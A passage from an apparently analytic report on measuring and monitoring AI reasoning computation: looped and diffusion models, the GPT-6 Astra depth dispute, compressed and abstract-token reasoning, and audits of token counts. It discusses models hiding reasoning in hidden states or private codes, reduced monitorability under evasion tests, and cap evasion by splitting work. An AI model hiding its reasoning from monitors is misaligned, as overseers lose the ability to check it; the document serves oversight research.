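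The contents of the blends can help show whether they carry hidden reasoning. When Engels and colleagues applied their 3 percent probability cutoff, more than 85 percent of the remaining tokens matched or resembled nearby final text, even in the first denoising steps. When they kept the top eight tokens regardless of probability, many were unrelated to the text. These unrelated tokens were mostly leftovers at positions where the model had already settled on one token, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

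Engels and colleagues also tested monitoring directly by giving another model the text that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had written and asking it to work out things such as whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. The two models were about equally easy to monitor. They note that the length of the answers may partly explain this. DiffusionGemma writes them in a series of blocks, and between blocks its reasoning has to pass through finished text, like any other model's.

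Useful steps can disappear within a block. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, but told it to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following terms and only then replaced it. The 3 appeared in the drafts but not in the answer, so it makes sense to treat the drafts as readable only if someone keeps them.

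If the model passed on only the draft and no blends, as some other diffusion models do, it would count as shallow under Redwood's rule. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that such models would still be harder to follow than models that write from left to right.

For looped models, a monitor might try to read the hidden state after every loop. Fatima shows in *When Depth Adds Nothing* that a test of this can easily mislead. She trained a tiny looped model on a task in which some inputs leaked information about the reward, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its hidden states. The probes worked perfectly at every loop, but so did probes that saw only the input. The result therefore gave no evidence that the hidden states revealed any reasoning. The DiffusionGemma experiments are stronger because Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the blends and showed that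 the model performed just as well.

### The dispute over Astra

People began debating these distinctions publicly in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Fortune*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the choice "potentially reckless".

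Kahn's article overstates the problem by describing the final answer as a looped model's only readable output. Loops add hidden computation before each token, but the model can still write out its reasoning. The important question is how much computation the loops add, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, addressed in his reply. He said that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Kahn, OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

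Supporters of this view argued that looping is no worse than ordinary depth. A model that runs its 32 layers twice is as deep as a model that runs 64 layers once. With the reference model's width and context, both come to 4,928 gates. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute.

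That argument is right about two models as they run today, but the critics were mostly worried about what developers might do next. Ryan Greenblatt compared the loop count to a dial that OpenAI could have set low for now and could easily turn up. An ordinary model's depth is fixed once it is trained, and training a deeper one is slow and expensive. With a looped model, a developer could do most of the training with a few loops and then run more, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. Going from two loops to 16 would raise the 32-layer model from 4,928 gates to 39,424. It would also require eight times the arithmetic per token, which would be expensive and show up clearly in a FLOP log. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, added that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

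"Within a factor of two" also leaves room for a significant change. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the recent growth rate of ordinary transformers, even doubling the depth would take years. The figure would be more informative if Pachocki had specified whether it covers one token or a whole answer, because the two can be very different with a shared cache.

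Nobody has established how much depth is too much. The blog post cites a definition by the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who treats a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. He counts about 400 operations in a pass of GPT-3, so the limit would allow 250 passes in a row. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers limits of this kind far too loose. He had asked specialists in circuit complexity, who agreed that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

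The choice of unit also matters. Roger's count for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, works out to about four operations per layer, whereas Redwood's formula gives the reference model 77 gates per layer. A hundred fed-back states come to 308,000 gates but only about 17,000 of Roger's operations, so they would exceed a limit of 100,000 only if it were set in gates.

### Astra's reduced monitorability

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) comes largely from adversarial tests, in which testers instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

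The timing made looping an obvious possible cause of the decline, but it doesn't show that looping was responsible. Pachocki had already said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

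Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle this, because OpenAI also changed the training data and the grading used in reinforcement learning. The explanations may also overlap, since extra depth is one way to make a model more capable, and a more capable model needs to write less down whatever its architecture. DiffusionGemma is slight evidence on the other side, because it is much deeper than Gemma 4 by one count and about as easy to monitor. But it is far less capable than Astra, and its blends were mostly guesses at the text.

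### Tests and disclosures that would help

A developer could test the effect of adding loops by running a looped model of frontier size with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 loops, with a little fine-tuning at each setting. At each setting, researchers would measure how well the model answers with and without written reasoning, and how easily a monitor can follow what it writes. If all three measures levelled off after a few loops, being able to add more would matter little. If ability without written reasoning kept rising while monitorability fell, Greenblatt's worry would be justified. The AI-written summary in the blog post covers looped models of up to 20 billion parameters and mentions no direct test of more loops at frontier scale.

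To test whether looping itself has an effect, the experiment would also need an ordinary model with the same depth, training data and overall ability. If the looped and ordinary models were equally hard to monitor, that would be some evidence for the argument that two loops of 32 layers equal one pass of 64. Comparing shallower and deeper models of equal ability would help separate the effect of depth from that of intelligence, though matching their ability might be difficult.

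Outsiders can't run these tests on a model whose design is secret, so the second requirement is that companies disclose depth. Redwood Research proposes that they publish independently verified depth figures for all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, as multiples of an open model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also disclosing the greatest depth at which a model can readily run and still perform well, which its current depth would not show. For a looped model, companies would disclose how many loops it can use productively as well as how many it uses now. They would also need to disclose whether any hidden state passes between tokens, sessions or agents, since each of these can extend a path that looks short within a single pass.

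## Where the measures part on compressed reasoning

A model that reasons in hidden states writes less but may compute as much as before. Compressing written reasoning can reduce the computation too. Suppose a developer trains the reference model to answer the seating question in 200 tokens instead of 1,000, and it still answers 3,600. Whoever pays for the chips saves about four-fifths of the cost. But a 1,000-token budget set to limit how much the model could reason now allows five times as much reasoning.

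Whether this is a real saving or a way to evade the budget depends on why the 800 tokens are missing. They may have been useless, or the model may have become better at the task and need fewer steps. The model may also now do those steps inside a forward pass or write them in a code of its own.

### Redundant text

Models write redundant text partly because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). Developers can subtract some reward for length, but a uniform penalty also discourages useful steps.

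*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes the penalty more selective. It focuses on tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain, which often mark places where it rechecks its work. For each question, the method uses an efficient answer from a group of attempts to decide where excess text begins. It spares the uncertain tokens before that point and penalizes those after it. On eight benchmarks, this shortened reasoning by up to 52.9 percent and raised mean accuracy by up to 3.8 percent, which suggests that much of the deleted text was unnecessary.

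Longer reasoning can accompany worse results. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a small Qwen model averaged 48.5 percent accuracy with about 11,200 tokens per answer. A quantized version, which stores its weights in fewer bits, averaged 37.8 percent with about 15,000 tokens. Penalizing words typical of overthinking cut the original model's answers to about 10,100 tokens without lowering its accuracy, while penalizing random words had little effect.

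Average accuracy can hide losses, however. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affected the accuracy of Qwen3 models mainly on questions they got right between 25 and 75 percent of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. On a test made up of questions that a model always or never solves, almost any cut in length would appear to leave accuracy unchanged.

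Lee and colleagues' early-stopping experiments also show that later text can matter. Across their models and problem sets, accuracy averaged 72.6 percent with the full token budget. When the system was allowed to stop once its answer seemed stable, accuracy fell to 69.0 percent with 80 percent of the budget and 56.7 percent with half. These budgets include the tokens used for probing, so these drops overstate the loss from removing the reasoning alone.

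### Steps folded into a forward pass

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed steps that a model needed. They first trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to write out long multiplication. Then they deleted a few tokens from the start of the working, trained the model to manage without them, and repeated this until no working was left. The deletions had to be gradual. In a test with seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens per pass through the training data worked worse than removing 8.

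For two nine-digit numbers, the full working took 246 tokens. After training removed all of it, the model still got 99 percent of the answers right and ran 11 times faster. The same model trained without any working got none right with nine-digit numbers and 29 percent right with four-digit numbers. Training had not added layers or weights, so the model's opaque serial depth was unchanged, and only a test of ability without written reasoning would show the difference.

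The model still wrote the answer digit by digit, starting with the least significant, so it had about 19 passes rather than one, and it could use each digit to help work out the next.

Training a model to stop writing out its steps can reduce its accuracy. On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 68 percent with written steps and 51 percent after training had removed them, though training it directly without steps gave only 38 percent. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do all the steps internally, but a version that still wrote some of them got over 70 percent right at four times the original speed.

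According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), the number of layers strictly limits how many steps a model can do internally. But a long written chain may fit into a few layers if its steps can run in parallel. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove this for a simplified transformer that multiplies a chosen set of values, each 1 or −1. Written reasoning takes 1,023 steps to multiply 1,024 values. The trained model multiplies them in pairs over repeated rounds, one round per layer, so it needs only ten layers.

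In this design, blank padding replaces the deleted steps, and each blank position holds an intermediate result. The number of passes falls about a thousandfold, but the amount of arithmetic hardly changes because the model still processes all the positions. Deng and colleagues' method shortens the sequence, so it reduces both the passes and the arithmetic.

### Tokens without human meaning

*Thinking Without Words*, a paper by IBM researchers, gives models 64 new abstract tokens, which start out meaningless, and lets them write up to 128 before each answer. In the first stage of training, the model sees the question, a written chain of thought and a series of abstract tokens. The answer can't attend to the written reasoning, so anything useful from it has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. Training then continues without the written reasoning and ends with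 reinforcement learning, which rewards abstract sequences that lead to good answers.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with the same model trained to reason in words:

| Test | Reasoning in words | Abstract tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 90.8%, 144 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens |
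| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens |

The counts include both the reasoning and the answer. If the limit of 128 abstract tokens also applied in the last row, at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens were ordinary text. On the hardest problems, the model probably still did much of its reasoning in words, after the abstract tokens.

The abstract tokens are more than filler. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, and keeping only the first 32 lowered it to 84.6 percent. A model trained with identical pause tokens instead scored 78.6 percent, below the original model's 82.4 percent. But the new vocabulary may account for little of the reduction in tokens, since Deng and colleagues' method, applied to the same Qwen model, reached 88.6 percent with 169 tokens.

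*CIRF* (2026) similarly converts written reasoning into short sequences of new tokens, each of which stands for a reusable reasoning operation. More complicated problems get longer sequences.

### Stronger models

A model can also need fewer tokens because it is better at the task. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, averaged 27,000 output tokens per task on a broad set of tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to get the same score. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 62 to Sol's 55.

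This doesn't show that Astra did a third of the computation. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, and the average coding task cost about 15 percent more with Astra. Prices are poor evidence of how much arithmetic a model does, but a larger or looped model could easily do more per token. Shorter runs also weren't always as good. On a test of professional work, Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, and its rating was about 45 points lower.

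Newer models don't always use fewer tokens. In an earlier report, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. The effort setting made a much larger difference. Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million tokens for the whole set of tests at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest. Its score rose from 58 to 66, though these scores aren't comparable with those in the later report. A comparison of token efficiency therefore has to specify the effort setting as well as the model.

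### Two hundred tokens in the reference model

Suppose the reference model gets the seating question right in each of these cases:

| Measure | 1,000 ordinary tokens | 200 ordinary tokens | 200 abstract tokens | No reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16 trillion FLOPs | 3.2 trillion FLOPs | 3.2 trillion FLOPs | 0.3 trillion FLOPs |
| Forward passes | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Whole chain of steps | about 3 million gates | 616,000 gates | 616,000 gates | 3,080 gates |
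| Opaque serial depth | 3,080 gates | 3,080 gates | 616,000 gates | 3,080 gates |
| Samples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic in the last column is for reading the question. With 200 ordinary tokens, the token count still tracks arithmetic and forward passes, but it doesn't track how much the model can achieve.

Opaque serial depth is the only measure here that distinguishes terse text from abstract tokens. Sheffield and colleagues don't count abstract tokens as readable, so the longest opaque stretch covers all 200 passes, for a depth of 200 × 3,080 gates. For terse text, the depth stays at 3,080 gates, even if an aggressive length penalty has made the text illegible.

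### Fixed caps loosen over time

As models become more efficient, they can do more under a fixed cap on any of these resources. For the reference model, this effect is as large for a cap of 16 trillion FLOPs or 1,000 passes as it is for the token budget. A cap on samples permits more when training raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. GPT-2 Small's progress at multiplication shows that even a cap on opaque depth can permit more, although the depth itself doesn't fall.

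In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for this drift in public test results. He grouped models by the half-year of their release and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period, but scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods. A fixed token cap therefore allows better results over time, although it may also hold newer models further below their best.

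Costs have fallen even faster. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since other ways of weighting the data give factors of 27 and 32,000. It also reflects cheaper chips and smaller models, so it is more relevant to a cap in dollars than to one in tokens or FLOPs.

### Recalibrating the caps

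A regulator or company could lower the caps as models improve by choosing a set of tasks, measuring the resources a new model needs to reach a certain score, and setting the cap below that. For limits on the computation used to train models, Ruiloba Portilla similarly recommends following the trends and adjusting the limits when necessary.

A recalibrated cap is only as good as the ability test used to set it. Astra has already saturated many of the tests of what it can do without written reasoning, so a cap set using those tests would miss further gains.

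A single token cap also can't suit every model. A limit of 30,000 tokens would cover Astra's average task but fall well short of the average for Fable 5.1 at its highest setting, even though the two models get the same score. Ruiloba Portilla found a similar gap between models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

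The right adjustment also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a tool-use test. A cap recalibrated on one of these tests could be far too loose or too tight for the other. He also warns that public results are too sparse to show whether the trade-off between training and inference is changing, and that they come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as science and mathematics.

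Recalibration is still practical for a company that runs one model on familiar tasks and wants to stop requests that have gone on too long. It is much less convincing for a limit on dangerous abilities across many companies, because each new model could need a new cap before anyone had tested it properly.

### Testing for a real saving

A developer who has both the original and the compressed model can investigate why the compressed one uses fewer tokens, starting by testing both on the same new problems. These should include many that the original solves only some of the time and some that are longer than those in training. If the compressed model does worse, part of the apparent saving comes from lost ability.

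The developer can then stop the original model at several points in its reasoning and make it answer. If its accuracy stops rising after 200 of the 1,000 tokens, the other 800 were redundant for this kind of problem. The developer needs to test many questions, because the model may write its answer of 3,600 early on one question and spend the remaining tokens checking it, but the same checks might catch a mistake on another.

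If the later text did matter, researchers should test both models without written reasoning, with and without filler. A large improvement in the compressed model would suggest that it now does more of its reasoning inside a forward pass. In that case, the model may use fewer FLOPs, but a monitor can also read less of its reasoning.

The paraphrasing check that Sheffield and colleagues discuss can test whether the 200 tokens contain a private code. It doesn't work on abstract tokens, because nobody can paraphrase them without knowing what they mean.

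None of this works as well for Astra and Sol, because they differ in too many ways to be a matched pair. Astra's higher scores without written reasoning make it likely that some of the work has moved inside the forward pass, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the drop in tokens this shift explains.

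## Which measures can be read in deployment, and by whom

Someone with copies of both models can test why a compressed model produces shorter outputs than the original. Most people who want to measure or limit inference-time computation have much less information. A customer gets a usage record, a cloud provider can see how heavily its chips are used, and a regulator depends mostly on what companies report.

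| Observer | What it can read | Delay | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running the servers | Tokens, passes, FLOPs, loops, samples, verifier calls and depth | Seconds | Its own logs |
| Outside assessor with access | The same records, plus its own tests | Days to months | That the records are complete |
| Customer | Tokens, price, elapsed time, its own requests and tool calls | Arrives with each response | The developer's token counts |
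| Cloud provider | Chip use, power and the likely type of work | Seconds | The chips' built-in counters |
| Regulator | Companies' reports, possibly chip readings | Up to months | Companies, assessors or tamper-resistant hardware |

### The developer's logs

Serving software already records most of what a developer needs. For each request, vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists the number of prompt tokens, how many of those the server had to process because they weren't cached, and how many tokens the model generated. It also lists the output limit, the number of samples the customer requested, and the time the request spent in the queue, in prefill, and in decoding. For speculative decoding, it lists the number of guessing rounds, tokens guessed, and tokens accepted.

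vLLM publishes these figures as histograms or running totals that pool many users' requests. An operator can see how many answers passed 1,000 tokens, but not which customers received them. To limit or audit individual requests, the developer needs a separate ledger with an entry for each request.

With such a ledger, the developer can calculate FLOPs from the usual formula. Suppose the reference model receives a 10,000-token prompt, with 9,000 of the tokens already cached, and generates a 1,000-token answer. It processes 2,000 new tokens, which takes 32 trillion FLOPs for the weights. The average context for these tokens is about 10,000 tokens, so attention adds 13 trillion, for a total of 45 trillion. If the ledger didn't record which tokens came from the cache, the developer would count all 11,000 tokens as new and get 216 trillion.

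vLLM can estimate FLOPs itself, and so can another serving system, according to SGLang's *production metrics*, but both give totals for each chip rather than each request. The estimate in vLLM comes from the model's dimensions and the current batch, not from a measurement. For a looped model, the formula has to include every loop.

Counting samples and verifier calls requires a log in the program that coordinates the search. The serving software records a call to a grading model as an ordinary request, and it has no record of a test suite run on a separate machine.

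Opaque serial depth follows from a model's design, so the developer can calculate it once for each model and configuration. The configuration includes the maximum context length, the cached entries that each loop can read, and any hidden states that pass between tokens, sessions or agents. Each request's record then needs only the model and configuration, plus the number of loops or latent steps if that can vary.

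Ability without written reasoning can't come from a request log. The developer has to test it separately and repeat the tests after further training.

### Readings from shared chips

Reading each request's computation from the chip would avoid the formula, but servers run many requests in the same pass and the chip's energy counter measures only their total energy. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical decoding pass of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 6.7 milliseconds on an H100. The counter updates ten times a second, so each reading covers about 15 passes, or nearly 4,000 tokens with 256 requests in the batch.

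Faster readings wouldn't solve the problem, because requests in a batch share much of the energy. This shared energy, mostly used to read the model's weights once per pass, made up 11 to 90 percent of the total, depending on the workload. A decoding pass used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256, so the energy per token fell by a factor of about 74, to 0.036 joules, although the arithmetic per token was the same.

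Operators often divide a batch's energy by token count, which can be very inaccurate. In one batch of eight, this method assigned 356 joules to a request with a long prompt and a short answer, when its fair share was 127. Fair share here means the Shapley value, the extra energy a request causes, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. Measuring it exactly takes 255 runs for eight requests and more than four billion for 32. An earlier paper, *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that splitting by tokens assigned roughly a quarter of a batch's energy to the wrong requests.

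The newer method assigns each request its own energy plus an equal part of the shared energy in every pass it joined. When all the requests started together, its total error was 0.4 to 4.3 percent of the batch's energy, compared with 13 to 61 percent for splitting by tokens. The calculation takes 47 microseconds per pass, and the estimate for each request is available when the request finishes. If requests join and leave at different times, a more accurate estimate requires replaying the scheduler's decisions afterwards.

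Even when a server's energy use is divided perfectly fairly among requests, each request's share depends on what else the server is processing. When the batch grew from 32 requests to 256, the share for each of the original 32 fell to between 29 and 86 percent of its earlier value. Energy per request is useful for billing and carbon reports, but it would be an odd cap on reasoning, since a model could reason for longer whenever the server was busy.

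### Outside assessors

An assessor with access to a company's logs can read the same measures as the company, though usually later. The assessor also needs a way to check that the logs are accurate, such as rerunning a sample of the work.

Rerunning a prompt rarely reproduces the answer exactly, because small rounding differences can change which token a model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most likely token. The paper's own method tolerates such differences. The company and the assessor first agree on a seed for the random numbers used to pick tokens. The assessor then runs the prompt and the company's answer through a trusted copy of the model in one parallel pass, and compares each token with the one the trusted copy would pick using that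 seed. When the company has followed the agreed settings, more than 98 percent of tokens match.

Within 300 tokens, this test could detect almost perfectly whether a company had secretly reduced the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits. A second version compares compressed hidden states and needs only two tokens. But the company has to send extra data, and the comparison shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it.

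If an answer passes the first test, the assessor can be fairly confident about the model, the settings and the token count, and can calculate the FLOPs. The test should also reveal a false loop count, since extra loops change a model's probabilities, but confirming this would need separate experiments. The test can't reveal answers that the company generated, discarded and left out of the log. A company that chose the seed itself could also generate 64 answers and disclose only the winning one.

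Cryptographic proofs would let an assessor check the computation without rerunning it, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a proof for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prepare and another 18 to complete.

Depth requires a different kind of check because companies want to keep their designs secret. In its September 2026 proposal for verified depth reports, Redwood Research suggests that assessors could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and that employees should have a way to report false statements to the assessor. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would state the greatest depth among models in significant use and the depth of the models that staff use most.

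Interviews are probably good enough to detect a change from 3,000 gates to 300,000, because many engineers would know about it. They are less suitable for verifying a claim such as "within a factor of two", because the answer depends on how someone optimized the circuit. The comparisons with open models described earlier would help verify such claims.

Companies could also report how much a new design improves scores without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves overall scores. If scores without written reasoning rose disproportionately, that would suggest more of the reasoning had become hidden. This comparison is useful because it measures what the model can do, but it depends on thorough testing, and Redwood recommends first fine-tuning the model on similar tasks.

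Redwood suggests that outside experts review the wider evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases depth. Reviews prompted by depth increases matter most for looped models, because a developer could raise a loop count in a day. The depth of ordinary transformers grows slowly enough that a review every six months is sufficient.

### What customers can check

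Customers receive a token count with each response but can verify only part of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning. The customer could count the other 326 with a tokenizer but had to rely on OpenAI's count for the hidden ones.

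*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that keeps most of the reasoning secret. The provider converts its reasoning into numerical fingerprints and combines them into a single cryptographic code. An auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints, checks that they match the code, and scores how well they fit the surrounding reasoning and the final answer. The audit caught an average of 94.7 percent of cases in which the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one. When 10 percent of the tokens were fake, it caught 40.1 percent.

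Genuine reasoning can also fail the audit. The check that compares passages with the answer wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine passages, partly because models explore ideas that don't contribute to the answer. An honest provider that failed the audit as a whole would have to reveal its reasoning to clear itself, so providers have little incentive to take part.

PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone. It uses a small language model trained on examples from the provider. In one test, about 64 percent of its estimates were within a third of the true length. The estimates are too imprecise to dispute the bill for one answer, but they might reveal heavy overcharging across thousands of answers.

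Even when customers can see all the text, they can't be sure of the token count, because a model can divide the same words into tokens in different ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes giving a trusted auditor access to the model's next-token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use and compares this with the provider's count. The auditor adds up the evidence of overreporting across answers and flags the provider if the total passes a threshold. In experiments, the auditor detected false reports within about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest provider.

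However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can overcharge and still pass all three audits, because each relies on evidence the provider controls. The paper concludes that reliable counts require hardware that certifies what it ran, cryptographic proofs, or a third party that reruns the work.

An accurate token count can also include deliberate padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by sending each question twice, once unchanged and once altered to encourage a longer answer. The alteration has much less effect if the provider is already padding its answers. The test had an average detection rate of 85.1 percent on four open models, with false alarms below 2 percent. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, but it can't show what those providers did internally, and it covers only text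 the customer can see.

### Effort settings and ARC-AGI-3

Customer controls mostly limit tokens. In ordinary decoding, a cap on output tokens also caps forward passes, and a thinking budget similarly limits reasoning. Task budgets and effort settings are only guidance. Willison (2026) lists effort levels of low, medium, high, xhigh and max for GPT-6 Astra. None of these controls limits opaque depth, and customers cannot tell whether a higher effort setting runs more loops per token.

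A higher effort setting can reduce the total cost of a task. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can learn unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra selects. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

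| Effort setting | Low | Medium | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, standard harness | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| Cost, standard harness | $38,166 | $48,090 | $40,705 | $26,098 |
| Score, provider adapter | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Cost, provider adapter | $21,298 | $19,285 | $18,817 | $17,332 |

The maximum setting was the cheapest in both harnesses, probably because a model that learns how a game works sooner needs fewer turns. In the standard harness, choosing medium effort to save computation would have cost 84 percent more and produced a much lower score.

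The best result, 99.9 percent, used the adapter and cost about $19,000, while the standard harness's best score, 62.7 percent, cost about $26,000. If price measured computation, this would mean the adapter let Astra score far higher with less computation. That may be true, since runs with the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast on the games that both harnesses solved.

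Readers can't tell from the price how much less computation Astra did, or what kind of computation it was. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so $26,000 could pay for 2.6 billion input tokens or 520 million output tokens. Processing the input tokens would take about five times as much arithmetic, not counting attention, but probably far fewer sequential steps.

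The bill also gives no information about the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, which ARC Prize can't see. If the state consists of ordinary reasoning text, the opaque serial depth stays the same. If it included hidden states, an opaque path could run from one request to the next.

ARC Prize runs the games, so it can count Astra's actions without relying on OpenAI. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. Customers can also count the tool calls an agent makes on their own computers. These counts measure how much the model interacted with its environment, but not how long it reasoned between actions.

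Price, energy and elapsed time can each roughly indicate computation when the model, hardware and type of task stay the same, but they can be very wrong otherwise. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, but estimates that electricity equal to their brains' energy use would cost 0.6 cents. Willison's subscription covered a 3D rendering job that would have cost $4.24 at Astra's per-token prices. Elapsed time includes waiting for other users' requests, and speculative decoding can shorten it without changing the output.

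### Cloud providers and regulators

A cloud provider that rents out chips may not see the tokens its customers' models generate, but it can read the chips' built-in counters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it was nearly as accurate with five seconds of data as with thirty. On the hardest kinds of unfamiliar work, including disguised training, its accuracy was only 43 to 87 percent.

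A cloud provider that knows its chips are running inference can set an upper bound on how much they computed. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour, enough for about 217,000 baseline answers from the reference model. The provider can't tell from the counters whether the chip answered many separate questions or worked on one long task, and can't use them to measure samples or depth directly.

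Chips shared by several customers are harder to monitor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that the software that divides a chip hides low-level readings and prevents observers from attributing the chip's use. The paper proposes supplementing stronger checks with measurements of timing and memory patterns, which don't require trusted hardware.

If a company owns its chips, it controls all the software, so a regulator also needs hardware that prevents the company from disabling the counters or sending false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on such hardware.

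An electricity meter outside the building would be harder to tamper with but would give much less detail. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter's reading as the combined power of one large training run and many smaller jobs, and compares this with the reading when inference replaces the large run. A meter might help detect the large run, but it couldn't separate one customer's inference from everyone else's. A regulator that wants to limit opaque depth or computation per task therefore has to rely on developers' records and on assessors who check them.

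### Work split across accounts

Each observer sees only the work that passes through its own systems, so a user can stay under a cap by dividing a task. Rahman and Tajdari describe the same tactic in training, where a developer might split a run among cloud providers to avoid a reporting threshold.

Suppose a user gives the seating question to ten accounts at different companies, all running the reference model. Each account writes 100 tokens of reasoning, and the user passes the text to the next. No account exceeds a 100-token cap, but together they write the full 1,000-token chain. The accounts can't share a cache, so each one rereads the question and everything written so far. This raises the total computation from about 17 trillion FLOPs to more than 90 trillion. Splitting parallel work adds much less computation, because independent sub-agents don't need to read each other's reasoning.

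Opaque serial depth resists this tactic better than the other measures do. If the accounts exchange only text, the longest opaque stretch is still one pass through one model, so a limit on each model's depth still works however many accounts the user opens.

Within one company, the developer can measure the computation for a whole task by tagging every sub-agent, retry and grading call with the same task identifier. The record of each call would also list the earlier calls whose results it used. The developer could then add up the records to get the total work and trace the links between calls to find the critical path.

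Published results would be more useful if they gave the number of samples along with the token count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks with six samples each, so readers can work out that each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens. Without the sample count, they couldn't tell whether the 335,000 tokens per task came from one chain or several.

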